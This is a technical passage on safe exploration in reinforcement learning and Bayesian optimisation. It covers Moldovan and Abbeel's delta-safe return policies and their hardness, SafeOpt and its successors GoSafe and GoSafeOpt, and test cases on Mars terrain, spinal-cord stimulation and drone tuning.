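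The danger remains in ordinary MDPs, and two of them are enough to show it. The first is the earlier strip at heights 3-3-3-1, where the rover gets half a point per step on the upper squares. The second is the same strip, except that the hollow gives a full point per step. A rover that never drops into the hollow can't tell the two apart, so on the second strip it would get half a point per step forever when it could have had one. If it must be asymptotically optimal in every four-state MDP, it therefore has to drop at least once, and on the first strip one drop is enough to trap it.

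Information that rules out the second strip protects the rover. If a map shows the reward in the hollow, the rover can compare rewards and stay away without losing anything. Smoothness in the reward can sometimes rule out the second strip too. Suppose the reward changes by at most 0.2 from one square to the next, and is 0.5 at the base and 0.2 at the rim. Then the reward in the hollow is at most 0.4, and the rover has no reason to go there.

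But suppose the reward on the rim is 0.5, the same as at the base. The reward in the hollow could then be as high as 0.7, and an asymptotically optimal rover would still have to drop in to find out. To stay safe, the rover needs a lower goal as well as smoothness, such as doing as well as possible among the places it can prove safe. A Bayesian agent may settle for a lower goal without being told to, because it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues' proposed agent, Mentee, leaves the exploring to a mentor. Each of these agents may miss a reward, and will never learn whether it did.

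## How can safety be defined as the ability to get back?

If the environment doesn't guarantee a way back, an agent can still restrict itself to plans that keep one open. Moldovan and Abbeel turned this idea into a formal definition in 2012. Engineers working on industrial plants had already used a simpler version.

### A backup policy for a gas turbine

*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) calls a step fatal if its reward falls below a fixed threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy starting there is guaranteed to avoid a fatal step. In a critical state, the agent can still avoid a fatal step, but at least one of its actions might cause one or lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe.

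Their test case was a simplified gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but it can also cause humming in the combustion chamber, which damages the turbine. The fuel level ranges from 0 to 1, and the controller can change it by only 0.05 per step. The humming grows on every step that the fuel is above 0.5. Suppose the fuel is at 0.95 and the humming at 1. By the formulas in the paper, the reward is then about 3.6, far above the fatal threshold of −1. Yet every possible sequence of actions from this state leads to a fatal step. Even if the controller cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the reward drops below −1 on the fifth step.

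Hans and colleagues gave the agent a backup policy and a safety function. The backup policy leads from a critical state back to known safe ground. A plant's existing controller may serve as this policy if it acts safely. The safety function estimates the lowest reward the agent will receive if it takes a given action and then follows the backup policy. In both of their simulated experiments, the agent explored large parts of the state space without a fatal step. However, the safety function was only an estimate, and they left open how large its error was. Moldovan and Abbeel object that a method can't be proven safe if it relies on a best estimate without accounting for the uncertainty in that estimate.

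### The δ-safe policy

Moldovan and Abbeel's definition involves two policies. The rover sets out from a home state $s_0$ and follows an outbound policy $\pi_o$. At some recall time $T$, perhaps because fuel is running low, the operators call it back, and it switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if

$$\text{there is a } \pi_r \text{ such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}\big[B_{s_0}\big]\Big] \;\ge\; \delta.$$

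In the innermost expectation, $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the rover reaches home at least once after the recall and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore the probability of getting home by following $\pi_r$ from $S_T$, the rover's state when it is recalled. The middle expectation averages over the possible values of $S_T$. Both expectations depend on the transition probabilities $P$, which the rover doesn't know, so the outer expectation averages over its belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over the possible values of $P$. The result must be at least the safety level $\delta$.

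For convenience, Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the recall comes with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it comes after about 100 steps on average.

On the four-square strip with heights 3-3-3-1, suppose the base is home and the rover knows the heights. A policy that shuttles among the upper squares is 1-safe. A policy that drives straight to the right lands in the hollow on its third move, so it gets home only if the recall comes before then, which has probability $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 0.03. If the policy first shuttles about and drops on its 300th move, the probability is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 0.95. A policy that is certain to fall unless recalled first can therefore still count as safe under the definition, as long as the fall is far enough in the future. In practice the rover makes a new plan after every step, and it would reject this one as the fall came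 closer, because with 20 moves to go its safety would be only 0.18.

In an ergodic MDP, every policy passes at any level, including $\delta = 1$. If the number of states is finite, even a rover that picks its actions at random will eventually return home with probability 1, whatever the transition probabilities are. So the definition protects only against traps. Corrosive dust on level ground doesn't affect the score unless the modeller treats "rover with a ruined instrument" as a separate state, from which the rover can't return to its undamaged home state. Moldovan and Abbeel say that their framework can include other constraints, such as a deadline for the return or a limit on the probability of leaving a listed set of states.

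### Simpler definitions that fail

The definition has many parts, which Moldovan and Abbeel justify with three small examples, each a case where a simpler definition fails.

The most natural alternative is to label states or actions as safe and forbid the rest. Their example against it has a home state S, a state B, a side state F, and a sink E that the agent can never leave. Here the agent knows all the probabilities.

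- From S, action *a* leads to B with probability 0.8 and to the sink with probability 0.2.
- From B, action *b* leads back to S, and *a* leads to F, from which *b* returns to B. These moves never fail.
- From B, action *c* leaves the agent in B with probability 0.9 and drops it into the sink with probability 0.1.

An agent that goes to B and then moves back and forth between B and F can still get home with probability 0.8, but one that goes to B and repeats *c* ends up in the sink. Both pass through B and begin with the same risky action, so neither B nor that action is safe or unsafe in itself. Safety also depends on how many times an action is repeated, which a fixed list of permitted actions can't capture. At a safety level of 0.7, with a late recall, a plan may use *c* once, since $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, but not twice, since $0.8 \times 0.81$ is about 0.65.

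This objection applies only when the required level is below 1. If the return must be certain and the agent knows the transition probabilities, each action can be labelled by whether it might lead somewhere without a sure way back, and repeating the action doesn't change its label. Hans and colleagues' categories are labels of this kind. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) again uses sets of safe states, for robots whose movements are random but follow known probabilities. It counts a state as returnable only if the agent has a guaranteed path back to the initial safe set through states that are themselves safe.

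The definition of safety must also require a single return policy that works in every world the rover considers possible. Requiring only that each world have some policy that works is much weaker. In Moldovan and Abbeel's example, there are two worlds, each with probability 0.5. The agent can move from S to B in both, but the way back runs through state U in one and through state L in the other. The agent is certain that a return policy exists but doesn't know which one, and a wrong choice is final, so its chance of getting home is 0.5. This is the "Heaven or Hell" problem on the return journey.

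Researchers now study this requirement as multiple-environment MDPs, which are finite sets of MDPs with the same states but different transitions. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee et al., 2025) illustrates them with a 52-card deck that has one card missing. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like, and then has one guess at the missing card. By waiting until all 51 remaining cards have appeared, the player can guess correctly with probability 1. If the deck instead has an extra copy of one card, the player can guess the card that turns up most often. The chance of being right approaches 1 as the player waits longer, but never reaches it.

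In both games the player can learn which world they are in before doing anything irreversible, but the agent in B can't. If it could look into both passages first and use what it saw, going to B would be perfectly safe. But Moldovan and Abbeel define a policy as a rule that depends only on the current state, so $\pi_r$ can't use anything the agent learned on the way out. Their rover partly compensates by replanning after every step.

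The third shortcut is to replace the belief with a single averaged model. Moldovan and Abbeel's diagram again has two equally likely worlds, and a policy that is unsafe under the belief becomes safe in the average of the two. To see how this can happen, suppose a gully's only exit is either always passable or never passable, with equal probability. A rover that drives in has a 50% chance of getting home. In the averaged model, each attempt to leave has an independent 50% chance of success, so a rover that keeps trying eventually gets out with probability 1.

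### Why the condition is hard to check

With a correct definition of safety, the rover must still check whether a plan satisfies it. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that this check is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof translates 3SAT, a standard problem in that family, into a question about getting home.

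A 3SAT problem is a logical formula made of clauses, such as

$$(U_1 \text{ or } U_2 \text{ or not } U_3) \text{ and } (\text{not } U_1 \text{ or } U_2 \text{ or } U_3).$$

The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

Moldovan and Abbeel turn each clause into a row of three squares, one for each of its terms. From its home state D, the agent can go to a state S. To return to D, it must cross the rows one after another, passing through one square in each. It can leave a square only if the term on that square is true. The agent believes that all combinations of truth values are equally likely, so each combination is a possible world.

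For the formula above, a route that uses $U_2$ in both rows is open in half of the worlds, while one that uses $U_1$ in the first row and "not $U_1$" in the second is closed in all of them. If no choice of values satisfies the formula, every route contains a contradiction of this kind, so the chance of getting home is zero. If some choice does satisfy it, a route through the terms made true by that choice is open in at least one world, and so succeeds with probability at least $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the number of variables. Deciding whether the policy "go from D to S and wait there" leaves a nonzero chance of return is therefore the same as solving the 3SAT problem.

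The theorem is worded more broadly, as a claim that deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard. But in this construction the agent may stay at home, which is always safe, so a $\delta$-safe policy always exists. The proof shows only that checking a given policy is hard.

It also works at safety levels around $2^{-n}$, which are too low for any rover operator to accept, but a small change extends it to realistic levels. Suppose the agent also assigns a probability of just under 0.98 to a world in which every square is open. The policy then reaches a safety level of 0.98 only if the original formula contributes the small remainder, so the check is as hard at 0.98 as before.

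The difficulty comes from uncertainty about the transitions. In a 2011 workshop version, Moldovan and Abbeel note that they can solve the corresponding problem efficiently when the transition probabilities are known. Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023) reach a similar conclusion for multiple-environment MDPs in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*. They prove that deciding whether one policy reaches a target with probability 1 in every environment on a list is PSPACE-complete, which researchers generally believe makes it even harder than 3SAT. The policy may also need memory that grows exponentially with the number of environments, because it has to keep track of which ones it has ruled out.

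The difficulty of the problem depends heavily on the length of the list. Chatterjee and colleagues showed that if the number of environments is fixed, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of success can be made arbitrarily close to 1. For thresholds below 1, such as 0.98, the problem is NP-hard even with two environments. These results concern success in the worst environment on the list, while Moldovan and Abbeel average over a belief, so the results don't carry over exactly to their setting.

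### A cautious substitute

Since the exact condition is out of reach, Moldovan and Abbeel replace it with a stricter one that a computer can check. They go back to the averaged model, which is easy to solve but too optimistic, and add a penalty large enough to cancel the optimism. For action $a$ in state $s$ the penalty is

$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\min(0,\; P_{s,a,s'} - p_{s,a,s'})\big],$$

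where $P_{s,a,s'}$ is the unknown true probability of moving to $s'$ and $p_{s,a,s'}$ is its average under the belief. The penalty is zero if the rover knows exactly what the action does, and negative otherwise. (The conference version of Moldovan and Abbeel's paper has "max" in place of "min" in the theorem, which would turn the penalty into a bonus. The full version is right.)

The penalty comes from an exact correction to the averaged model. The correction is needed because the probability of reaching $s'$ and the value of being there may be linked, as in the gully, where if one attempt fails in a given world, every later attempt in that world fails too. It multiplies $P_{s,a,s'} - p_{s,a,s'}$ by the value of $s'$ in each world and averages the result. Those values are hard to compute, but they are probabilities of getting home, so they lie between 0 and 1. Moldovan and Abbeel assume the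 worst within that range. They count $s'$ as worth 0 in worlds where the transition to it is more likely than average and 1 where it is less likely, so the result can be too low but never too high.

The gully example shows how much too low the estimated chance of getting home is. Let $q$ be the probability that the exit is passable. The penalty for each attempt is then $-2q(1-q)$, and the expected number of attempts under the averaged model is $1/q$. The total penalty is therefore $-2(1-q)$, which makes the estimated chance of getting home $2q - 1$.

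| Probability that the exit is passable | Averaged model alone | True chance of getting home | Averaged model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The substitute doubles the probability of failure in every row, so a rover with a safety level of 0.98 would enter this gully only if it were at least 99% sure it could get out. The rover rejects some plans that are safe enough, but it never accepts one that falls short of the safety level according to its own belief.

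The rover can now plan in two steps:

1. It finds the best return policy. It solves an ordinary MDP in which it gets one point for reaching home and pays the penalty $\sigma$ for every uncertain move on the way. This gives a number $v^*_s$ for each state $s$, a lower bound on the chance of getting home from there.
2. It finds the best outbound policy. It maximizes the reward plus the usual bonus for exploration, subject to the constraint

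$$\mathbb{E}^{\gamma p}_{s_0,\pi_o}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big((1-\gamma)\,v^*_{S_t} + \gamma\,\sigma_{S_t,A_t}\big) \;\ge\; \delta,$$

where $A_t$ is the action at step $t$, and the superscript $\gamma p$ means that the rover uses the averaged model and that its trip may end at any step with probability $1-\gamma$.

The steps can be separated because the return policy appears only in $v^*$. A better return policy loosens the constraint and has no drawback, so the rover can find the best one first. Each step can be solved as a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. The second step often yields a policy that chooses at random among several actions. In practice this led to aimless wandering, so Moldovan and Abbeel have the rover take the safest of those actions. The rover then updates its belief and repeats both steps.

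### Home is wherever the rover now stands

In Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm, home changes as the rover moves, although the story of the recall suggests a fixed place such as a landing site. Each round of planning begins by setting $s_0$ to the current state. The rover checks that it could get back there, takes one step, and then treats the new square as home. Moldovan and Abbeel's 2011 version has a simpler form of the same rule, in which a move from $s$ to $s'$ is safe if some policy is guaranteed to lead from $s'$ back to $s$.

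When the guarantee is certain, the choice of home makes little difference, because a rover that can undo every move can undo all of them in turn and get back to the landing site. At a level of 0.98, the method does not guarantee a return over the whole journey, because each new plan may carry its own 2% risk and these risks can add up over a long trip.

Moving the home state also changes what happens after a failure. If the rover falls into a crater, the crater floor becomes its home in the next round. Every plan for driving around on the floor then counts as safe, and the algorithm continues as if the fall had not happened. Definitions of regret that measure an agent's performance only from its current state have the same problem.

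### Grid worlds and a crater on Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method in 2012 on two kinds of simulated terrain. The simpler one was the grid with heights from 1 to 5. Entering a square revealed the exact heights of the squares around it, and the rover's exploration bonus grew with the number of unknown squares a move would uncover.

In one of these worlds, the safe rover did not go south-east until it had explored elsewhere and found a way back. A rover with the same bonus but no safety constraint got stuck on its third move. In another world, the way back from the east depended on a single unseen square, which would block it at one of its five possible heights. The true chance of return was 0.8. At $\delta = 1$ the rover stayed out of the east, and it went there only when Moldovan and Abbeel lowered $\delta$ to 0.6, the value the penalty gives for $q = 0.8$.

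They also generated random grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, with varying numbers of impassable squares. Rovers with the safety constraint uncovered a larger fraction of the map than those without it, even though the constraint only removes options. The unconstrained methods are efficient only in ergodic environments, and these grids weren't ergodic, so a rover without the constraint could get stuck in a pit and stop exploring.

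For the second terrain, Moldovan and Abbeel used satellite height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20 m squares. The simulated rover had the slope limits of the Mars Science Laboratory and explored for 15,000 steps. Moldovan and Abbeel measured success by the reduction in entropy, meaning how much of the rover's uncertainty about the heights had disappeared.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
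|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious rover in the table learned more than twice as much, and the one at 0.70 learned 11 times as much. Moldovan and Abbeel also tried the averaged model without the penalty. At a nominal level of 0.98, it did as badly as no constraint at all, so the error in the gully example also matters on realistic terrain.

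These figures come from one piece of terrain, with one result for each level, so they aren't enough to estimate how often a rover at 0.70 would be lost. A level of 0.70 allows a large risk, and the rover that learned the most may also have been lucky.

At $\delta = 1$ the rover had to be certain of a way back, so it couldn't explore Mars at all. On the grid it saw exact heights and could sometimes be certain. On Mars, Moldovan and Abbeel modelled the heights as Gaussian variables, which have no upper or lower limit, so there was always some chance that the climb back would be too steep. The steepest slope the rover could climb, 5 degrees, rises 1.75 m over 20 m. If the rover estimates a climb of 1 m over that distance from satellite data alone, the uncertainty in the height difference is at least 0.35 m, which leaves a chance of nearly 2% that the climb is too steep. A measurement from 20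 m away reduces the uncertainty to about 2 cm and makes the chance minute, but not zero.

At 0.98, 15,000 steps of planning would take about a day of computing for a map of only 5,000 squares. Moldovan and Abbeel considered this almost as efficient as planning with known dynamics. Turchetta and colleagues later tested SafeMDP at the same coordinates on Mars. They called Moldovan and Abbeel's method demanding "even for small state spaces".

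### No promise of a complete map

The 2012 theorems limit the rover's risk but don't guarantee how much it will explore. Moldovan and Abbeel had been more hopeful in their earlier workshop paper, arguing that a rover that makes only reversible moves stays within a region where every square is reachable from every other. The usual guarantees would then apply there, and the rover would eventually explore the whole region.

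This argument leaves out the difference between a reversible move and one known to be reversible. In the grid with the unseen square, the rover could have returned from the east in four worlds out of five, but at $\delta = 1$ it stayed away in all of them. The penalty widens this gap by ruling out additional plans that meet the required level. In the full paper, Moldovan and Abbeel therefore call their method safe but "potentially sub-optimal".

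A guarantee of completeness has to specify which places the rover could prove safe from evidence it can gather without taking a forbidden risk, a more modest target than everywhere it could safely visit. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition has no such set. Their belief about heights wouldn't have helped much in finding one, because it treats the height of each square as independent of the others, so measuring one square reveals nothing about its neighbours.

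## What does SafeOpt gain from a known safe starting set?

Moldovan and Abbeel couldn't guarantee how much of a map their rover would explore. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) proves such a guarantee for a simpler problem. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, repeatedly chooses from a finite set of decisions $D$, such as the possible settings of a medical device. Each decision $x$ has an unknown value $f(x)$, which each trial measures with noise. SafeOpt looks for the decision with the highest value, but it must never try one whose value is below a safety threshold $h$. The same function measures both reward and safety, though later versions separate the two.

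SafeOpt needs a known safe starting set to choose its first trial. Before it has any data, the lower ends of the GP's intervals are too low to certify any option as safe. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the reason for requiring a safe seed set $S_0$. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) estimate uncertainty differently, but both still assume a non-empty set of options that are safe from the start.

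The 2015 problem statement requires only that the seed set contain at least one safe decision, but the theorem requires every decision in the set to be safe. The stronger condition is necessary because SafeOpt may try any of them.

### How SafeOpt picks a trial

Each round has five steps:

1. For every decision, SafeOpt computes the GP's interval $\mu_{t-1}(x) \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ and keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals for that decision. The result has a lower end $\ell_t(x)$ and an upper end $u_t(x)$. For seed decisions, the lower end starts at $h$.
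2. It updates the certified set $S_t$. A decision $x'$ belongs to the set if some decision $x$ that SafeOpt has already certified satisfies $\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant and $d$ the distance between the two.
3. It finds the expanders, the certified decisions that might enlarge the set. A decision $x$ is an expander if at least one new decision would pass the test in step 2 with $u_t(x)$ in place of $\ell_t(x)$.
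4. It finds the possible maximisers, the certified decisions whose upper end is at least as high as the best lower end in the set.
5. Among the expanders and possible maximisers, it tries the decision with the widest interval.

Suppose the safety threshold is 0, $L$ is 1, and the interval at $x = 0$ has narrowed to between 0.9 and 1.1. SafeOpt then certifies every decision up to $x = 0.9$. If the interval at $x = 0.9$ still runs from 0 to 1.2, that decision is an expander, because a true value of 1.2 would certify everything up to $x = 2.1$. It is also a possible maximiser, because its upper bound of 1.2 exceeds the lower bound of 0.9 at $x = 0$. Its interval is wider than the one at $x = 0$, so SafeOpt tries $x = 0.9$ instead of repeating $x = 0$. Unlike in R-MAX, where optimism sent the rover over the ledge, optimism here only affects which certified decision SafeOpt tries next.

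Sui and colleagues tested whether expanders help by comparing SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the certified decision with the highest upper confidence bound. They used 100 random functions with 100 random seeds each. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck at a local peak because it neglected low-value decisions at the edge of the certified set that would have let it certify better ones. SafeOpt did better on average. An algorithm without any safety rule found higher values than either, but some of its trials were unsafe.

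### The theorem and the width of the intervals

The theorem has four assumptions:

- The function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$.
- The square of its RKHS norm is at most $B$.
- The measurement noise averages zero whatever has happened before, and it never exceeds a fixed bound.
- The seed set is not empty, and everything in it is safe.

Whether anyone can know $L$ and $B$ in advance is a separate problem. If they are right, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability, both of these hold:

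$$f(x_t) \ge h \;\text{ for all } t \ge 1, \qquad f(\hat{x}_t) \ge f^*_\varepsilon - \varepsilon \;\text{ for all } t \ge t^*.$$

Here $x_t$ is the decision SafeOpt tries in round $t$, and $\hat{x}_t$ is its current recommendation, the certified decision with the highest lower end. The benchmark $f^*_\varepsilon$ is the highest value in the safely reachable set. To construct that set, start with $S_0$ and apply the following rule until nothing changes:

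$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \{x \in D : f(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge h \text{ for some } x' \in S\}.$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ is there because no finite number of noisy measurements reveals $f(x')$ exactly.

The safety half follows from a short chain of inequalities. If SafeOpt certifies $x'$ from $x$, then

$$f(x') \;\ge\; f(x) - L\,d(x,x') \;\ge\; \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \;\ge\; h.$$

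The first step uses the Lipschitz constant, and the last is the certification test. The middle step holds only if the interval at $x$ contains the true value, so $\beta_t$ must be large enough that, with probability $1-\delta$, the interval for every decision in every round contains the true value.

Sui and colleagues use $\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$, where $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could give about the function. In the 100th round, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma_t$ as low as 1, the interval extends at least 363 standard deviations in each direction. An agent that cautious would hardly ever certify anything new. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig use a much tighter formula in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*:

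$$\sqrt{\beta_t} = B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $B$ now bounds the norm itself, $\sigma$ describes the noise, and $\gamma$ is the information term for the measurements so far. With $B = 2$, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\gamma = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives about 3.5 standard deviations. In their robot experiments they simply used 2. They explain that a constant value roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, which is weaker than limiting it over the whole run.

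The proof of the other half of the theorem starts with a period in which the certified set stays the same. SafeOpt keeps measuring its most uncertain candidates, so their intervals shrink. Once all the expanders' intervals are narrower than $\varepsilon$, either the next measurement enlarges the set or the set already covers everything safely reachable. Because there are finitely many decisions, the set can grow only finitely many times.

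### A peak that SafeOpt never finds

Suppose the decisions are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 5, with 0 as the only seed. The threshold is $h = 0$, with $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The true function is piecewise linear and falls from 1 at $x = 0$ to 0.5 at 0.9, 0.2 at 1.3 and 0.1 at 1.4. It is below zero between 1.5 and 2.5, then climbs to a peak of 1.4 at $x = 4$.

| Certify from | True value there | Value minus ε | Certified up to |
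|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.4 |

Certification stops at 1.4. Perfect measurements would extend it only to 1.5, where the value is 0. If $L$ is correct, the rule also cannot certify points across the gap. A certificate that reaches a given distance from $x'$ also covers every point closer to $x'$, so a certificate from the left that reached 2.5 would also cover 2, which is unsafe.

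The best reachable decision is the seed itself. After exploring, SafeOpt recommends a decision whose value is within 0.1 of the seed's. This satisfies the theorem because the benchmark is 1 instead of 1.4. From a seed at 3, where the value is about 0.47, SafeOpt could certify 3.3, then 3.9, then the peak. A seed at 2.6 is safe and on the right side of the gap, but its value of about 0.09 is smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the rule certifies nothing from it.

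The theorem also doesn't promise a quick result. The waiting time $t^*$ is the first round for which

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma^{-2})} \cdot \frac{|\bar{R}_0(S_0)| + 1}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|$ is the number of decisions reachable with perfect measurements, 16 in this example. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $t^*$ is more than 16 billion, even if $\gamma_t$ is only 1. Sui and colleagues ran their tests on random functions for 100 rounds. The theorem's safety half applies from the first round, but its promise of a near-best decision has little practical force at that scale.

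### The hidden reset

SafeOpt does not check for returnability because Sui and colleagues restrict it to bandit problems, in which "decisions do not cause state transitions". They say this allows simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees than Moldovan and Abbeel could offer for MDPs.

As an MDP, a SafeOpt problem has a single state, and every decision leads back to it, so the problem is ergodic for any $f$. The distance in the certification rule measures how similar two decisions are, and the agent doesn't have to travel it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) still lists as a limitation that methods based on safe Bayesian optimisation, the family to which SafeOpt belongs, typically ignore the structure of sequential problems.

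The proof relies on this fresh start for two reasons. First, SafeOpt narrows an interval by measuring the same $f(x)$ repeatedly, which works only if $f$ stays the same. Second, step 1 keeps only the overlap with earlier intervals, so the lower end of an interval can never fall. Suppose the lower end at 1.3 is 0.15, and a trial then reduces every value of $f$ by 0.3. The true value at 1.3 drops from 0.2 to −0.1, but the decision stays in the certified set because the algorithm has no rule for removing it.

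### When a trial changes the patient

In one of its first tests, SafeOpt chose electrode configurations for stimulating the spinal cord after an injury. Good configurations produce strong activity in the leg muscles, but bad ones are often painful and set back rehabilitation. The test used recorded data from 351 stimulations of injured rats across 126 configurations, so SafeOpt's choices could not affect an animal. It explored a large part of the reachable configurations and made very few unsafe choices.

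The 2018 study tested StageOpt, a variant of SafeOpt that first enlarges the certified set and then looks for the best decision in it. This suits cases where safety and benefit need different measurements. For example, doctors could begin by asking only about comfort. One tetraplegic patient did 564 trials of a gripping task over 10 weeks. StageOpt chose no unsafe stimulation pattern, and after about 400 trials its choices were better than the physicians' best.

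Sui and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that StageOpt assumes a static environment. Here, that means assuming that neither the patient's condition nor their response to stimulation improves over time, although the therapy is meant to bring improvement. Desautels (2014), who used a related algorithm to stimulate live rats, had already mentioned patients' "time-varying responses to the stimuli".

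Studies of similar treatments suggest that such changes can be large. *Motor recovery after activity-based training with spinal cord epidural stimulation* describes four people with severe spinal injuries who gradually regained the ability to stand during training with stimulation. Another patient could at first move their legs voluntarily only while the stimulator was on, but at a later follow-up could move voluntarily and stand without it, according to *Electrical Stimulation and Motor Function Rehabilitation in Spinal Cord Injury*.

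It isn't clear how much of this comes from the stimulation. *Stimulation parameters of epidural spinal cord stimulation for functional recovery* warns that most of the evidence comes from uncontrolled case reports, and that patients almost always also had intensive training. The cause doesn't matter for SafeOpt's theorem, because $f$ changes either way, but it does matter for the comparison with the physicians. If the patient's grip improved over the 10 weeks anyway, the algorithm may account for only part of the improvement.

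A patient who is recovering slowly changes little between trials, but an injury can cause a large, sudden change. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* notes that slightly too much current in the wrong place is enough to start a seizure. Measurements taken before a seizure may no longer describe the patient afterward.

### When a trial damages the robot

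The robot experiments in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* tuned the controller of a small quadrotor drone. In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move one metre. Over 30 trials with a two-parameter controller, the algorithm tried no unsafe setting.

These resets were imperfect because the drone never started from exactly the same place. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig treated the differences as measurement noise, which the theorem requires to average to zero. This is reasonable for small offsets that average out, but a bent propeller would shift every later measurement in the same direction. They also mention that each trial causes some wear.

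One run ended in a serious crash. Its only safety measure was how closely the drone followed its target position, which rewarded aggressive settings. Those settings amplified sensor noise until the drone crashed, and the score dropped more abruptly than the smoothness assumptions allowed. The researchers aborted the run. When they added a limit on how fast the drone could rotate, the algorithm stopped expanding before it reached unsafe settings. After a failure like this crash, the hidden reset also has to provide a working drone.

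SafeOpt can allow for some changes if it can observe them. The same paper includes a version with context variables, such as battery level or weather, that the algorithm takes into account but doesn't choose. Its theorem assumes that for every context that arises, at least one decision is already known to be safe. If wear were a context, this would rule out damage so severe that no decision is known to be safe, which is close to assuming that there are no traps.

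*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) updates the certified set as $f$ drifts, using limits on how much $f$ can change between time steps. A crash could exceed any limit chosen for ordinary drift.

### Crossing a gap by watching the run

In the numerical example, SafeOpt had to stop at the gap because it treats a trial as instantaneous, choosing a setting and then learning the result. A robot trial takes time, so an operator who sees the robot heading for a wall can intervene. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this opportunity to intervene to test settings that haven't been certified as safe.

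GoSafe certifies pairs, each consisting of a controller setting and a state from which that setting is safe. It works in three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state.
2. It explores other starting states, to learn where each setting can safely take over.
3. It tries uncertified settings and monitors the robot's state. If the state reaches the border of the region where a safe takeover is possible, GoSafe switches to a certified backup setting.

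In the example, a trial at 2 would have to end in a switch, because the system would otherwise break the constraint. A trial at 4 might finish without a switch, in which case GoSafe would add 4 to the certified set and explore around it with SafeOpt.

Baumann and colleagues tested this on a Furuta pendulum, a rotating arm that must keep a pole balanced upright. After 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second, GoSafe began trying uncertified settings. It stopped most of those trials early but eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. For comparison, they ran a method that only discourages unsafe trials. It found a similar controller after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another.

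GoSafe's second stage becomes impractical for systems with more than about three state variables. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, avoid it by collecting backups from ordinary safe runs. If a run with setting $a$ was safe from start to finish, it was also safe from every state along the way, so $a$ is a valid backup for all of those states. GoSafeOpt stores these pairs. During a risky run, it continues from state $x$ only if some stored pair $(a_s, x_s)$ satisfies

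$$\ell_n(a_s) \ge L_x\big(\|x - x_s\| + \Xi\big)$$

for every safety constraint. Here $\ell_n(a_s)$ is the certified safety margin of the backup, $L_x$ limits how fast safety can change with the state, and $\Xi$ is the farthest the system can move between two measurements. With a margin of 0.3, $L_x = 1$ and $\Xi = 0.05$, the run may continue up to 0.25 away from the stored state. Beyond that, GoSafeOpt switches to the backup with the largest margin.

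In a simulated reaching task with a robot arm, Sukhija and colleagues ran GoSafeOpt 20 times for 200 trials each. It reached a separate safe region that SafeOpt never found, and came within 0.007 of the best value from an exhaustive search. About 99.9% of the trials were safe, leaving roughly 4 failures in 4,000. All the failures came from the part of the algorithm that works like SafeOpt, and none from the trials of uncertified settings.

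Crossing gaps requires several assumptions that SafeOpt doesn't make:

- The algorithm can measure the system's state at regular intervals, and it knows a limit $\Xi$ on movement between measurements.
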